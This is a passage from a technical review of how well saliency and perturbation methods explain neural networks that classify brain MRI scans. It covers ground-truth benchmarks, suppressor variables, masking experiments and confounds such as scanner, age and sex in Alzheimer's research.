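The calculation also applies to maps that miss the hippocampus. In the middle scenario, the likelihood ratio for such a map is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and the chance that it is faithful falls from 50% to 20%. Highlighting the hippocampus raises that chance by 10 percentage points, while missing it lowers the chance by 30. The average change is zero because 75% of maps highlight the hippocampus. If someone blames every miss on the method's imprecision, a hit should not raise their confidence by the full 10 points. Leonardsen and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a map in which the expected region did not rank highest, but they attributed this to the method, which weakened the case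 for reading other LRP maps literally.

Nobody has measured the true value of the 0.60. The map of the untrained network suggests that it may not be small, and both LRP and Grad-CAM have failed tests in which researchers knew the right answer. Comparing more maps with the hippocampus cannot show whether the maps are faithful, because faithful and unfaithful maps are most likely to agree there. A more informative test would be to train a network on a signal placed in an unexpected region and check whether the map highlights that region.

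## Tests in which the right region is known in advance

Tests with a known right answer are hard to build from real brain scans because most parts of the brain vary together. Earlier researchers used simpler checks instead.

### Random weights and radiologists' outlines

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right region. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, which destroys what the network has learned. After each step they made a new map of the same picture. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed while the upper layers became random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks abrupt changes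 in brightness without using a network.

Several versions of LRP have the same problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explained why in *When Explanations Lie*. Some LRP rules pass relevance only along positive inputs, so each layer mixes the relevance from the layer above in non-negative proportions. After many layers, the result barely depends on where the relevance started. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. One network's output depends only on the left unit in the top layer, and another's only on the right. After one layer, the relevance is split 60:40 in the first network and 40:60 in the second. After five layers, the splits are 50.02:49.98 and 49.98:50.02. The two maps are practically identical, although the networks rely on different units.

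Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that a map highlights the right place. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that meaningless noise passes easily, since one noisy picture doesn't resemble the next. The test can still detect maps that don't depend on the network.

Other groups compared maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on images of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. Each method failed at least one of the study's criteria, which included the randomisation test, and all located disease less well than networks trained for that task. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) found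 that Grad-CAM was the best of seven methods but did worse than radiologists, especially on small or irregularly shaped findings.

The outlines show where the disease is, which may not be what the network used. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is visible on the X-ray. If the network relies on the tube, a faithful map will highlight it and get a low score. A low score can mean that the map is wrong or that the network relied on something other than the disease. Comparing brain maps with published anatomy has the same weakness.

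### A target that only one region can predict

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, dealt with this ambiguity by changing what the network has to predict. They used unaltered scans of about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank. Earlier tests had often inserted artificial lesions or, like Wang and colleagues' test, brightened the hippocampus. A network trained on such scans learns to detect the artificial mark, and an explanation method that finds the mark may still fail on natural differences between brains.

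Siegel and colleagues explain why the volume of the left hippocampus does not work as a target, even though software can measure it on every scan. Hippocampal volume varies with head size, age and the general loss of brain tissue, and so does the size of the ventricles, which widen with fluid as the brain shrinks. The ventricles are large and dark with sharp borders, so a network can measure them more easily than a small, curled piece of grey matter. It can predict hippocampal volume fairly well from the ventricles alone. If the saliency map then highlights the ventricles, nobody can tell whether the map is wrong or the network used them.

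The team therefore removed the brain-wide part of each measure in four steps:

1. They collected measurements of many other regions, 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex. They left out every measurement related to the target. For the left hippocampus, they excluded the volume and brightness of both hippocampi.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation between people. One component might mainly reflect overall brain size, for example.
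3. They used linear regression to predict the target from these components.
4. They subtracted the prediction and kept the remainder.

For the hippocampus they used 45 components, so the corrected measure is

corrected volume = h − (b₀ + b₁c₁ + … + b₄₅c₄₅)

where h is the measured volume, the c's are a person's values on the components and the b's come from the regression. Suppose one person's hippocampus measures 3.9 cubic centimetres and the components predict 3.7. Another person, with a smaller and older brain, has a hippocampus of 3.3 where the components predict 3.1. Both have a corrected volume of +0.2. Their ventricles may differ greatly, but ventricle size no longer helps to predict the target.

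The researchers mapped which voxels correlated with the corrected measure and chose by eye the number of components that best confined the correlations to the target region. Of the voxels that correlated significantly with hippocampal volume, 11% lay in or near the hippocampus before correction and 90% after.

As a stronger check, they set the target region to zero in every scan and trained a new network on the altered scans. The table shows R², the share of the variation between people that a network can predict, for four of the ten targets.

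| Target | Uncorrected, full scan | Corrected, full scan | Corrected, region blanked out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume of the left hippocampus | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Volume of the left caudate | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Thickness of the left short insular gyrus | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the brain stem | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The network could predict almost nothing without the hippocampus. The main exception was the brain stem, which the false-positive figures below exclude.

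The more the team blanked out, the less precisely this experiment locates the information. The paper gives the margin around each region inconsistently, as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. With a 20 mm margin, the blanked volume around the hippocampus would be on the order of 100 cubic centimetres and would include the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the temporal horn. The experiment would then show only that the information lies somewhere in that volume. This could reveal that a map highlighting the brain stem is wrong, but not that a map has confused the hippocampus with the amygdala.

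Blanking out the hippocampus also cannot rule out suppressors, which are regions that predict nothing on their own but can improve a prediction when the hippocampus is visible. To predict the corrected volume, a network has to estimate both the size of the hippocampus and the size expected for that brain, which depends on other regions. Performance would therefore collapse without the hippocampus even if the network used those other regions. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that in medicine a map should highlight only regions directly related to the target. That is a reasonable preference, but it means that some of what they count as error could accurately show what the network uses. Blanking out everything except the hippocampus would show how much the network gains from the rest of the brain.

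### From single regions to brain age

The study has four stages, which become more realistic and less certain.

| Stage | What the network predicts | Region that a map should highlight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single regions | One corrected measure | The region measured |
| Artificial diseases | An invented diagnosis based on two corrected measures | Both regions |
| White matter lesions | The total volume of a person's lesions | That person's lesions |
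| Brain age | The person's age | Regions known to change with age |

For one of the two artificial diseases, a "patient" was anyone in the top 40% for corrected thickness of the postcentral gyrus (a fold of cortex that processes touch) and in the bottom 40% for corrected hippocampal volume. The team dropped people in the middle fifth on either measure, which left 7,258 patients and 22,010 controls. The network classified 80% correctly. For the other disease, which combined a large gyrus rectus (a fold at the base of the frontal lobe) with a small caudate, the network reached 83%. Calling everyone a control would have been right 75% of the time in both cases, so the networks had learned something but still made many errors.

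White matter lesions are bright spots that become common with age and often accompany damage to small blood vessels. Their location and extent vary from person to person, so a fixed map of the usual locations cannot score well for everyone. The network predicted total lesion volume with an R² of 0.93. The team used automatic outlines of each person's lesions as the ground truth.

The brain-age stage has no ground truth. The researchers ranked 101 regions by how strongly a map highlighted them and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that an earlier study had linked to ageing. A random ranking would match about 17% of those regions. The list is also broad, since it includes the whole cerebral cortex and the whole cerebral white matter. A good score shows only that a map looks plausible, and the same is true of comparisons with the Alzheimer's literature.

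### How the scores work

The main score is relevance mass accuracy, the share of the map that falls in the right place:

relevance mass accuracy = relevance inside the correct region / relevance in the whole map

If the values on a map add up to 200 and those inside the hippocampus add up to 50, the score is 0.25. A uniform map would score less than 0.01 because the hippocampus is so small. The score doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of the correct region, which is sensible because the network may have used only part of it.

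The true positive rate is the share of people for whom the correct region ranks among the three most highlighted. A region's rank depends on the 99th percentile of the map's values inside it, so that a few stray voxels don't determine the rank. With about 100 regions, random maps would score around 0.03.

To calculate the false positive rate, the researchers extended the correct region by 2 cm on all sides and took the 99th percentile of the map's values inside this larger area. A person counted as a false positive if any part of the map outside the area was brighter than that value. A rate of 0.70 therefore means that 70% of people had at least one misleading bright spot more than 2 cm from the correct region, not that 70% of the map was wrong.

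Before scoring, the team ignored the sign of each value, blurred the maps slightly and removed everything below the 99th percentile. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that the ranking of methods can depend on the threshold and recommends scores that don't need one. Siegel and colleagues tried five thresholds between 0 and the 99th percentile. Using the best one for each method and task hardly changed the scores or the ranking, so the threshold probably does not explain their results.

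### Grad-CAM, LRP and SmoothGrad

The networks were ResNet-50s, a common type, adapted to three-dimensional scans. The table shows how often Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad found the correct region, and how often LRP and SmoothGrad highlighted something far from it. The range for LRP covers four widely used sets of rules.

| Target | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, true positives | LRP, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives |
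| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
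| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM almost never found the hippocampus, even though the network needed that area to predict the target. Its coarse grid explains only part of this failure. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid raised the rate for the hippocampus to 0.65 but lowered the rate for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08. Someone who doesn't already know the right region cannot tell which layer to trust. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test, so its maps depend on the network, yet they often highlight the wrong part of the brain.

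LRP often highlighted unrelated regions, in patterns that spread across both hemispheres. Poor predictions do not explain these errors, because SmoothGrad produced false positives in only 4% of people even with the network that had the lowest R² (0.27, for the short insular gyrus). The artefacts tended to appear where tissue meets fluid, such as around the ventricles and the brain stem. The hippocampus borders the temporal horn of a ventricle, so an artefact there could easily be mistaken for a sign of Alzheimer's disease. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens in patients' scans.

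SmoothGrad, which here averaged the gradients of 20 noisy copies of each scan, had a significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. It also located the white matter lesions best, although its maps were less sharp for individual people's lesions than for single regions.

The differences between methods can reverse a scientific conclusion. The team trained a network to estimate age, then applied each method to that network and the same scans of 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. In the maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the ventricles contributed more to the age estimate in patients, which would suggest that the network counts the effects of the disease as ageing. In the maps from SmoothGrad and two related methods, the ventricles contributed less in patients, which would suggest that the network had learned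 to discount those effects.

The two methods that did badly are also the most popular. A 2021 review that Siegel and colleagues cite lists 23 brain-imaging applications of Grad-CAM or a close relative and five of LRP. A 2023 review lists nine for Grad-CAM, three for LRP and one for SmoothGrad. Kerstin Ritter, a senior author on the new study, had also worked on Böhle and colleagues' LRP study of Alzheimer's patients.

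The poor results came from standard LRP rule sets that other groups had tuned on photographs, so they do not show that LRP fails in general. The most basic LRP rule, which amounts to multiplying each voxel's value by its gradient, did well. The researchers suspect that the tuned rules emphasise sharp edges, exaggerate very bright or dark voxels, and discard or play down inputs that lower the output. Playing down those inputs may do little harm when a model only decides whether a photograph shows a cat, but it matters when the output is a volume that can go down as well as up. LRP rules designed for brain scans might avoid these faults, although a study using them would need to test them first.

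The ranking of methods stayed the same with a second type of network, DenseNet-121. The team did not test transformers, which process images quite differently, and used only two kinds of MRI. The participants were volunteers from the general population, so the tests did not show how the methods perform on brains with severe Alzheimer's atrophy. A University of Tübingen project, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* (2026–2028), is extending the comparison to more types of network and to patterns seen in patients.

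These tests take a lot of computing time, since each network for the single-region targets took about two days to train on specialised hardware. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) looked for a faster substitute by comparing seven automatic scores for maps on UK Biobank and ADNI scans. Only one score consistently agreed with measured brain differences and radiologists' judgments. It measures how similar the maps remain when researchers retrain the network from a different random start. Stability is desirable, but it cannot replace a test with a known answer, because an edge detector produces the same map for every network and would get a perfect score.

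### Why the ranking reversed on photographs

Siegel and colleagues also tested the methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 7,769 outlines of the objects in them. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring well and SmoothGrad doing worse.

They attribute this to differences between photographs and brain scans. Photographs usually show a large object with clear edges, which a network recognises by combining simple features into complex ones. Grad-CAM uses the last layers, where a network for photographs represents whole objects. A slightly thinner cortex or a bright spot in the white matter is not a whole object, so the network may detect it in earlier layers. LRP emphasises edges, which helps to outline a dog but can mislead on a brain scan, where the sharpest edges surround the ventricles.

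This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot prove it. The outlines on photographs show where the object is, but a network may also use the background, as the classifier that recognised wolves by snow did. Methods that highlight objects neatly therefore have an advantage in such a test, whether or not they show what the network used. The tasks also differed in that the photographs were two-dimensional and the networks named objects, while most of the brain networks predicted a number. The safest conclusion is that good results on photographs are weak evidence that a method is reliable on brain scans.

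### When the network uses a suppressor

Stefan Haufe, whose work on coefficient maps explains how suppressors arise in linear models, also co-wrote the UK Biobank study. His group has built several benchmarks to test whether explanation methods for neural networks highlight suppressors too. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, the group applied many methods to linear models of simulated data. LRP and two popular general-purpose methods, LIME and SHAP, gave importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a case with two measurements and shows that most of the methods studied must give importance to suppressors whenever the noise is correlated.

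An example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* shows how a suppressor enters a saliency map. There are two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The network sees three measurements:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The third measurement contains only the disturbance, so it is unrelated to the label. The best model uses it to clean up the other two:

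f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

The gradient of f with respect to the three measurements is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For a person with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, this is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor gets the strongest colour on the map. For a person with s₁ = s₂ = 1, it is (1, 1, 0), so the suppressor gets no colour. A saliency map can therefore highlight a suppressor in some people and not in others, which could look like evidence of disease subtypes.

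The paper's remedy, PatternLocal, extends the activation pattern to neural networks. It approximates the network with a linear model around one person's scan, then calculates how each measurement varies with that model's output among similar scans. In the example, the covariance of x₃ with the output is σ²(w₁ − w₂ + w₃), where σ² is the variance of the disturbance and the w's are the three components of the gradient. The sum in brackets is s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂) = 0, so the suppressor gets a value of zero. This result is exact only if the neighbourhood of similar scans is wide enough to preserve the whole population's correlations.

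Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested 16 methods on pictures with 64 × 64 pixels. Each picture contained one or two Tetris-like shapes, made of four blocks each, on a noisy background, and the networks had to classify the shapes. In one version the researchers blurred the background, which gave neighbouring pixels similar noise. A network could then use the background beside a shape to estimate and subtract the noise on top of it. Blurring made the maps worse in most cases. No method was best throughout. When the shapes could appear anywhere on a blurred background, a simple edge detector that used no information about the network beat nearly all the methods, though Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes stood out unusually clearly in that version. They also found that networks with similar accuracy could have very different maps.

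PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods on the harder versions of this benchmark, though edge detectors matched or beat it with moving shapes on blurred backgrounds. The PatternLocal paper also reports results on MRI slices with artificial lesions, a data set from *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). PatternLocal matched these lesions better than LIME did, and the edge detectors failed in the published examples because the lesions had no clear edges.

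These benchmarks count a highlighted suppressor as an error, even though a map that shows one may be faithful to the model. Scoring well on them is therefore different from passing a test of faithfulness alone, and a study should state whether its maps need to show what the model uses or only regions associated with the disease.

### Explanations by changes of shape

A saliency map shows which regions matter to a network, but not which features of those regions. If the hippocampus is highlighted, the network could be responding to its size, its shape or its brightness in the scan. Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, trained a second network to deform a scan by shifting each voxel slightly until the classification changes. Training penalises large or abrupt shifts, and the design prevents tissue from folding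 over itself. The shifts in the resulting counterfactual scan show which structures had to grow or shrink for the classification to change.

To check the method, the researchers simulated a disease. They randomly assigned people to a healthy or a diseased group, then distorted each diseased scan by either shrinking white matter in the cerebellum or deforming the right ventricle. A classifier recognised the disease with 99.8% accuracy. The average shifts appeared where the researchers had distorted the scans, whereas integrated gradients also highlighted places where nothing had changed.

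The team then divided the brain into five large regions and applied the shifts either in only one region or everywhere else. For the simulated disease, shifts in the region containing both distortions were necessary and sufficient to change the classifier's answer in more than 99% of images. This is direct evidence about what the classifier used, but it only narrows the location to a large part of the brain. The test was also favourable to the method, because the simulated disease consisted of smooth distortions, the kind of change the second network can produce. Arudkar and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable for diseases that mainly alter brightness.

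They also applied it to a classifier for Parkinson's disease, which was 78% accurate on scans from 54 people. Shifts in the region containing the brain stem were enough to change the classification of 93% of healthy people's scans and 99% of patients' scans. They interpret this as atrophy of the brain stem, a known feature of the disease. But in their results, the brain stem had to expand for a healthy scan to be classified as Parkinson's disease. The two statements conflict unless one of them uses the opposite convention for the direction of the shifts. An ordinary saliency map would not have revealed this conflict, because it would have highlighted the brain stem whether it had to shrink or expand.

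Unlike the simulation, the Parkinson's result could also reflect differences between scanners. All the patients came from one study, but about five in six of the healthy people in the training data came from two others. If the scanners in these studies distort images slightly differently, the classifier could use the distortion, and the method would display it as a change in anatomy. Suppressors can appear in the same way because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a counterfactual may include a variable that changes the model's output when altered but would have no effect on the disease.

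### A faithful map of an invented disease

A method that passes the UK Biobank test can be trusted to some extent to show what similar networks use. If SmoothGrad highlights the hippocampus in an Alzheimer's classifier, the network probably relies on that area or its immediate surroundings, whereas the same result from Grad-CAM is much weaker evidence.

The artificial diseases show that a map can be correct without showing disease. For one of them, the "patients" were volunteers whom the researchers had selected because their hippocampi were small for their brains and their postcentral cortex was thick. SmoothGrad correctly highlighted the hippocampus and the postcentral gyrus, since the network used both regions and both differed between "patients" and controls. The map would look the same whether a hippocampus had been small from birth or had shrunk through disease.

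## Experiments that remove or alter parts of the scan

Researchers can test more directly whether a network relies on the hippocampus by altering the hippocampus in a scan and running the network again. Saliency methods estimate a region's influence from gradients or layer activity, and in the UK Biobank tests these estimates were often wrong. If a network gives a scan a 0.9 probability of Alzheimer's disease, and 0.4 after only the hippocampus is altered, the alteration must have caused the drop.

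It is harder to interpret a result in which the output stays the same. Suppose an invented network measures the damage to the hippocampus, h, and the widening of the temporal horn beside it, t, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

output = min(1, h + t)

A patient with h = 1 and t = 1 gets an output of 1. Restoring only the hippocampus to normal leaves the output at 1, and so does restoring only the temporal horn. Tested alone, each region appears not to matter, although the network uses only these two. The output falls to 0 only if both regions change together. Real models can behave similarly. In *Non-invasive Neural Decoding in Source Reconstructed Brain Space* (2024), which decodes brain activity recorded outside the head, masking any single region lowered accuracy by at most about 3%. The paper suggests that the relevant activity may be spread over many regions, though a third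 of the voxels belonged to no region and so were never masked.

Researchers can mask a region in the scans they give to a trained network, which shows whether that network uses the region. They can also train a new network on scans without the region, which shows whether other regions could replace it. The two methods can give very different results. In the earlier example with the L1 penalty, the model put all its weight on the left hippocampus. Setting the left volume to its average would give everyone the same score, so the model would become useless. But a model retrained on the right volume alone would have a correlation of 0.58 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.60 for the original model.

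### Masking a finished network

In *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) trained a network on ADNI scans that reached 77% accuracy. They then covered each region of a brain atlas in turn and measured the region's relevance by how much the probability of the correct diagnosis fell. In patients, the middle temporal gyrus had 29.7% of the total relevance, the inferior temporal gyrus 14.8% and the hippocampus 4.1%. They conclude that the network focuses on the medial temporal lobe in particular, but the top two regions lie mostly on the outer side and underside of the temporal lobe.

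These percentages understate the importance of the hippocampus because they give more weight to larger regions. Each voxel gets the full drop in probability from covering its region, and the percentages add up these values over all the region's voxels. The percentage for the middle temporal gyri is about seven times that for the hippocampi, but the gyri are also about five times as large in this atlas, so covering them lowered the probability only about one and a half times as much. Rieke and colleagues also point out that covering one region at a time can miss relevance spread over large parts of the cortex.

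What replaces the covered tissue also matters. Covering one corner of a photograph of a dog doesn't change what animal it shows, but a hole in a healthy brain scan can look like the tissue loss in a patient's brain. Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, argue that covering tissue can therefore change the correct diagnosis, and that it produces images unlike any in the training data. Rieke and colleagues likewise suspected that their network had mistaken the patch for atrophy. Dyrba and colleagues' sliding cube, which halved the grey matter instead of deleting it, reduced this problem but still left sharp edges.

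Nigri and colleagues' alternative, the Swap Test, uses only real tissue. To explain a patient's scan, they copy a small cube from it into the same place in a healthy person's scan and record the network's new output. They repeat this for every position and average the results over several healthy people. To explain a healthy person's scan, they copy its cubes into patients' scans. The Swap Test did better than ordinary masking on the paper's numerical criteria. The cubes may not fit exactly, because the researchers aligned the brains only by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing them.

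Swapping can also show effects that masking misses. In the invented network, putting a patient's hippocampus into an otherwise healthy brain gives min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, which shows an effect of the hippocampus that masking did not. Masking can likewise show effects that swapping misses. If a network required both signs of damage and computed min(h, t), masking either region would bring the output to 0, but copying only one of them into a healthy brain would change nothing. Both tests are therefore worth running. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes a similar pair of methods, one that deletes the fewest regions needed to make a network fail and one that keeps the fewest regions it needs to stay accurate.

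Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, searched for the smallest repair that would make patients look healthy to a network. Their input was a map of the probability that each voxel is grey matter. A mask m changes the value X of voxel u to

X′(u) = m(u)·X(u) + (1 − m(u))·1

so m = 1 leaves the voxel alone and m = 0 fills it with pure grey matter. The team adjusted m until the network classified the patients as healthy, with penalties for changing many voxels or scattering the changes. They did this for five networks, which had an average balanced accuracy of 88% on new ADNI scans.

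The five regions that each mask changed most always included at least one hippocampus and at least one parahippocampal gyrus. They included the fusiform gyri for four of the networks and the amygdalae for three. A mask made for ADNI patients also worked on patients from the Australian AIBL study, where it lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis to less than 0.1%. This is strong evidence that changes in and around the medial temporal lobe can reverse these networks' classifications. The effect may not come from the hippocampus alone, since the same mask can fill in the temporal horn. The networks may also use other regions, because the search favours the smallest sufficient change. The masks of the five networks did not always overlap, although the networks had the same design and largely the same training scans.

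### Training on the hippocampus alone

If other regions carry the same information as the hippocampus, a network given only the hippocampus should do about as well as one given the whole brain. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) compared the two, using networks trained on one scan or repeated scans per person from ADNI. The table shows their balanced accuracy in distinguishing patients from controls in three test sets.

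| Test set | Hippocampal region, one scan | Whole brain, one scan | Hippocampal region, repeated scans | Whole brain, repeated scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADNI | 89% | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| AIBL | 84% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| OASIS | 69% | 67% | 73% | 68% |

Neither input was consistently better. The ADNI test set had only 200 people, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. In cross-validation, a linear SVM using whole-brain grey matter reached 87 to 88%, about the same as the best networks.

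Other groups obtained similar results with smaller inputs. In *Ensemble of ROI-based convolutional neural network classifiers*, networks given only one hippocampal region still had high accuracy, classifying 90.7% of patients and controls correctly from the left region and 86.8% from the right. *Multidimensional classification of hippocampal shape features discriminates Alzheimer's disease* (2017) reports 94% accuracy for an SVM that used only the shape of the hippocampi, which was better than classification by hippocampal volume and comparable to whole-brain methods of the time.

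Models sometimes do better with a smaller input. *Biomarker identification by interpretable maximum mean discrepancy* reports an AUC of 0.85 for a network that saw only selected pixels, mostly in the hippocampus, and 0.81 for the same network with the entire image, though the margins of error (0.04 and 0.05) overlap. In *Comparison of Transfer Learning and Conventional Machine Learning*, restricting the input to the inner structures of the brain, including the hippocampus, made no difference to telling patients from controls, but it raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 for the harder task of predicting who would progress from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. The whole scan includes the smaller region, so models that did worse with the whole scan must have failed to use it well. With data from a few hundred people, a network given fewer irrelevant voxels has less opportunity to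 learn coincidences.

These experiments show that the hippocampal region alone is enough for high accuracy in such samples, but they do not show that a network given the whole brain uses it. The result also depends heavily on which patients are included. *Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features* (2026) found larger hippocampi in patients whose disease did not begin with memory loss than in typical patients. A model given only the hippocampus would probably miss more of these patients, and this would be hard to detect in a sample with few of them.

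The opposite experiment is to train on the brain without the hippocampus. When Siegel and colleagues did this with their corrected measures, prediction collapsed, but only because they had first removed the variation that regions share. Alzheimer's disease shrinks many regions together, so a network would probably still distinguish patients from controls quite well without the hippocampus. Researchers would need to blank out the same box in every scan, large enough to cover anyone's hippocampus, because a hole that followed the border of each person's hippocampus would reveal its volume.

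### Scans reduced to black and white

In 2025, a team in Graz, Austria, tested the effect of removing shades of gray from scans, rather than removing a region. They took 990 ADNI scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls, and made eight versions of the input by varying two steps. The first was skull-stripping, in which software removes the skull and other non-brain tissue. The second turned every voxel black or white, depending on whether its brightness was below or above a threshold. They trained a network on each version and made saliency maps with LRP.

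| Input | Accuracy | Correlation of the heatmaps with the reference model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole head | about 71% | 0.13 |
| Skull-stripped (reference) | 82% | – |
| Skull-stripped, black and white | 78–82% | 0.51–0.58 |

Converting a scan to black and white removes the shades of grey within the tissue. With a low threshold, the brain becomes a white shape with black ventricles and furrows. The border between the hippocampus and the neighbouring white matter disappears, but the fluid beside the hippocampus remains visible. The networks' accuracy fell by at most four percentage points. Even that drop may be due to chance, because the scans came from only 360 people. Each accuracy therefore has a standard error of about two points if each person is counted once.

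The researchers concluded that the networks relied on volume and shape, especially the brain outline left by skull-stripping, and made little use of the tissue's texture. They consider this outline a shortcut because preprocessing creates it. It would be a shortcut if, for example, the software cut closer to the tissue in patients than in controls for technical reasons.

But real tissue loss changes the outline as well. As the brain shrinks, its furrows widen and its ventricles expand, and both changes remain visible in a black-and-white picture. A network that measures them is using atrophy, though not a kind specific to Alzheimer's disease. The rise from 71% to 82% also has two possible explanations: skull-stripping may have introduced a useful artefact, or it may have helped by removing skin, bone and neck tissue that vary between people for unrelated reasons. Researchers could check this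 by stripping the test scans with different software, which would change the errors along the border but not the patients' atrophy.

The accuracies, which do not depend on LRP, show that a network can classify these scans well without shades of grey. They do not show that the reference network did not use those shades, because each version of the input had its own network. The claim that the networks used the outline of the brain depends on LRP, which often produced false highlights where tissue meets fluid in the UK Biobank tests. After skull-stripping, the outline is among the sharpest edges in the picture, so LRP might highlight it whether or not the network used it. The heatmap correlations have the same weakness. The reference scans and the black-and-white scans share an outline, which could make their maps similar, while whole-head scans have their sharpest edges elsewhere, which could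 make their maps different.

The outline also complicates a recent attempt to build a network whose regional contributions are known exactly. *RegionFM* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) divides the brain into up to 15 groups of regions and makes a separate scan for each, in which the group keeps its original brightness and the rest of the brain takes on the group's average brightness. A large pretrained network converts each scan into a list of numbers, from which a linear model calculates the group's contribution. The final score is the sum of these contributions and a constant, so no saliency method is needed.

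The best version had an AUC of 0.85 on scans of 552 patients and 552 controls, compared with 0.94 for a network trained on the whole scan. The lateral temporal lobes and the ventricles contributed most to the difference between patients and controls, followed by the frontal lobes, the parietal lobes and the white matter. The groups that contain the hippocampus were not among the top five, partly because Zhang and Tang counted the left and right medial temporal lobes as separate groups but both lateral temporal lobes as one. The model can also divide its weights among groups that shrink together. Every regional scan still shows the outline of the whole brain, because the filling stops at the brain's edge. Although the contributions are exact, a regional one such as the "frontal" contribution may therefore include information about overall brain shape.

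### Age, sex, head size and scanner

Masking can show that a network relies on the hippocampus, but the hippocampus may be useful to the network for reasons other than the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers, image resolution and demographic differences among the cues that medical networks can exploit. Any of these cues can cause a map to highlight the hippocampus or leave it out.

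Sex is a simple example. Suppose healthy men have hippocampi of 3.6 cubic centimetres on average and healthy women 3.2, because men have larger heads, and that a disease does not affect the hippocampus. If 80% of the patients but only 20% of the controls are women, the patients' average is 3.28 and the controls' is 3.52. A network can use this 7% difference, and a faithful map will highlight the hippocampus. Now suppose that 80% of the patients are men, 80% of the controls are women, and the disease destroys 0.24 cubic centimetres of each hippocampus. Both groups then average 3.28, so a group-difference map shows nothing there, although every patient has lost tissue.

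Age can also exaggerate or hide the loss, depending on whether the patients are older or younger than the controls. Correcting for such differences, as Dyrba and colleagues did before training, can remove part of the disease signal too. If researchers estimate the effect of age from a sample in which the patients are older, the estimate will include some of the disease's damage, which is then subtracted along with the effect of age.

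Scanners can affect the measurement itself. If most patients were scanned on a machine that shows less contrast between grey and white matter, the software may underestimate the size of their hippocampi, and the map will highlight a difference that is not in the tissue. If the machine instead leaves a recognisable trace elsewhere in the image, the network can learn to detect it and rely less on the hippocampus. Restricting the input to the hippocampus does not guarantee that a model will work on data from elsewhere. In the comparison of hippocampal and whole-brain networks, both fell to between 67% and 73% on OASIS, a data set with different scanning and diagnostic criteria. The paper cautions that the labels are not equivalent, so the scanners may account for only part of the drop.

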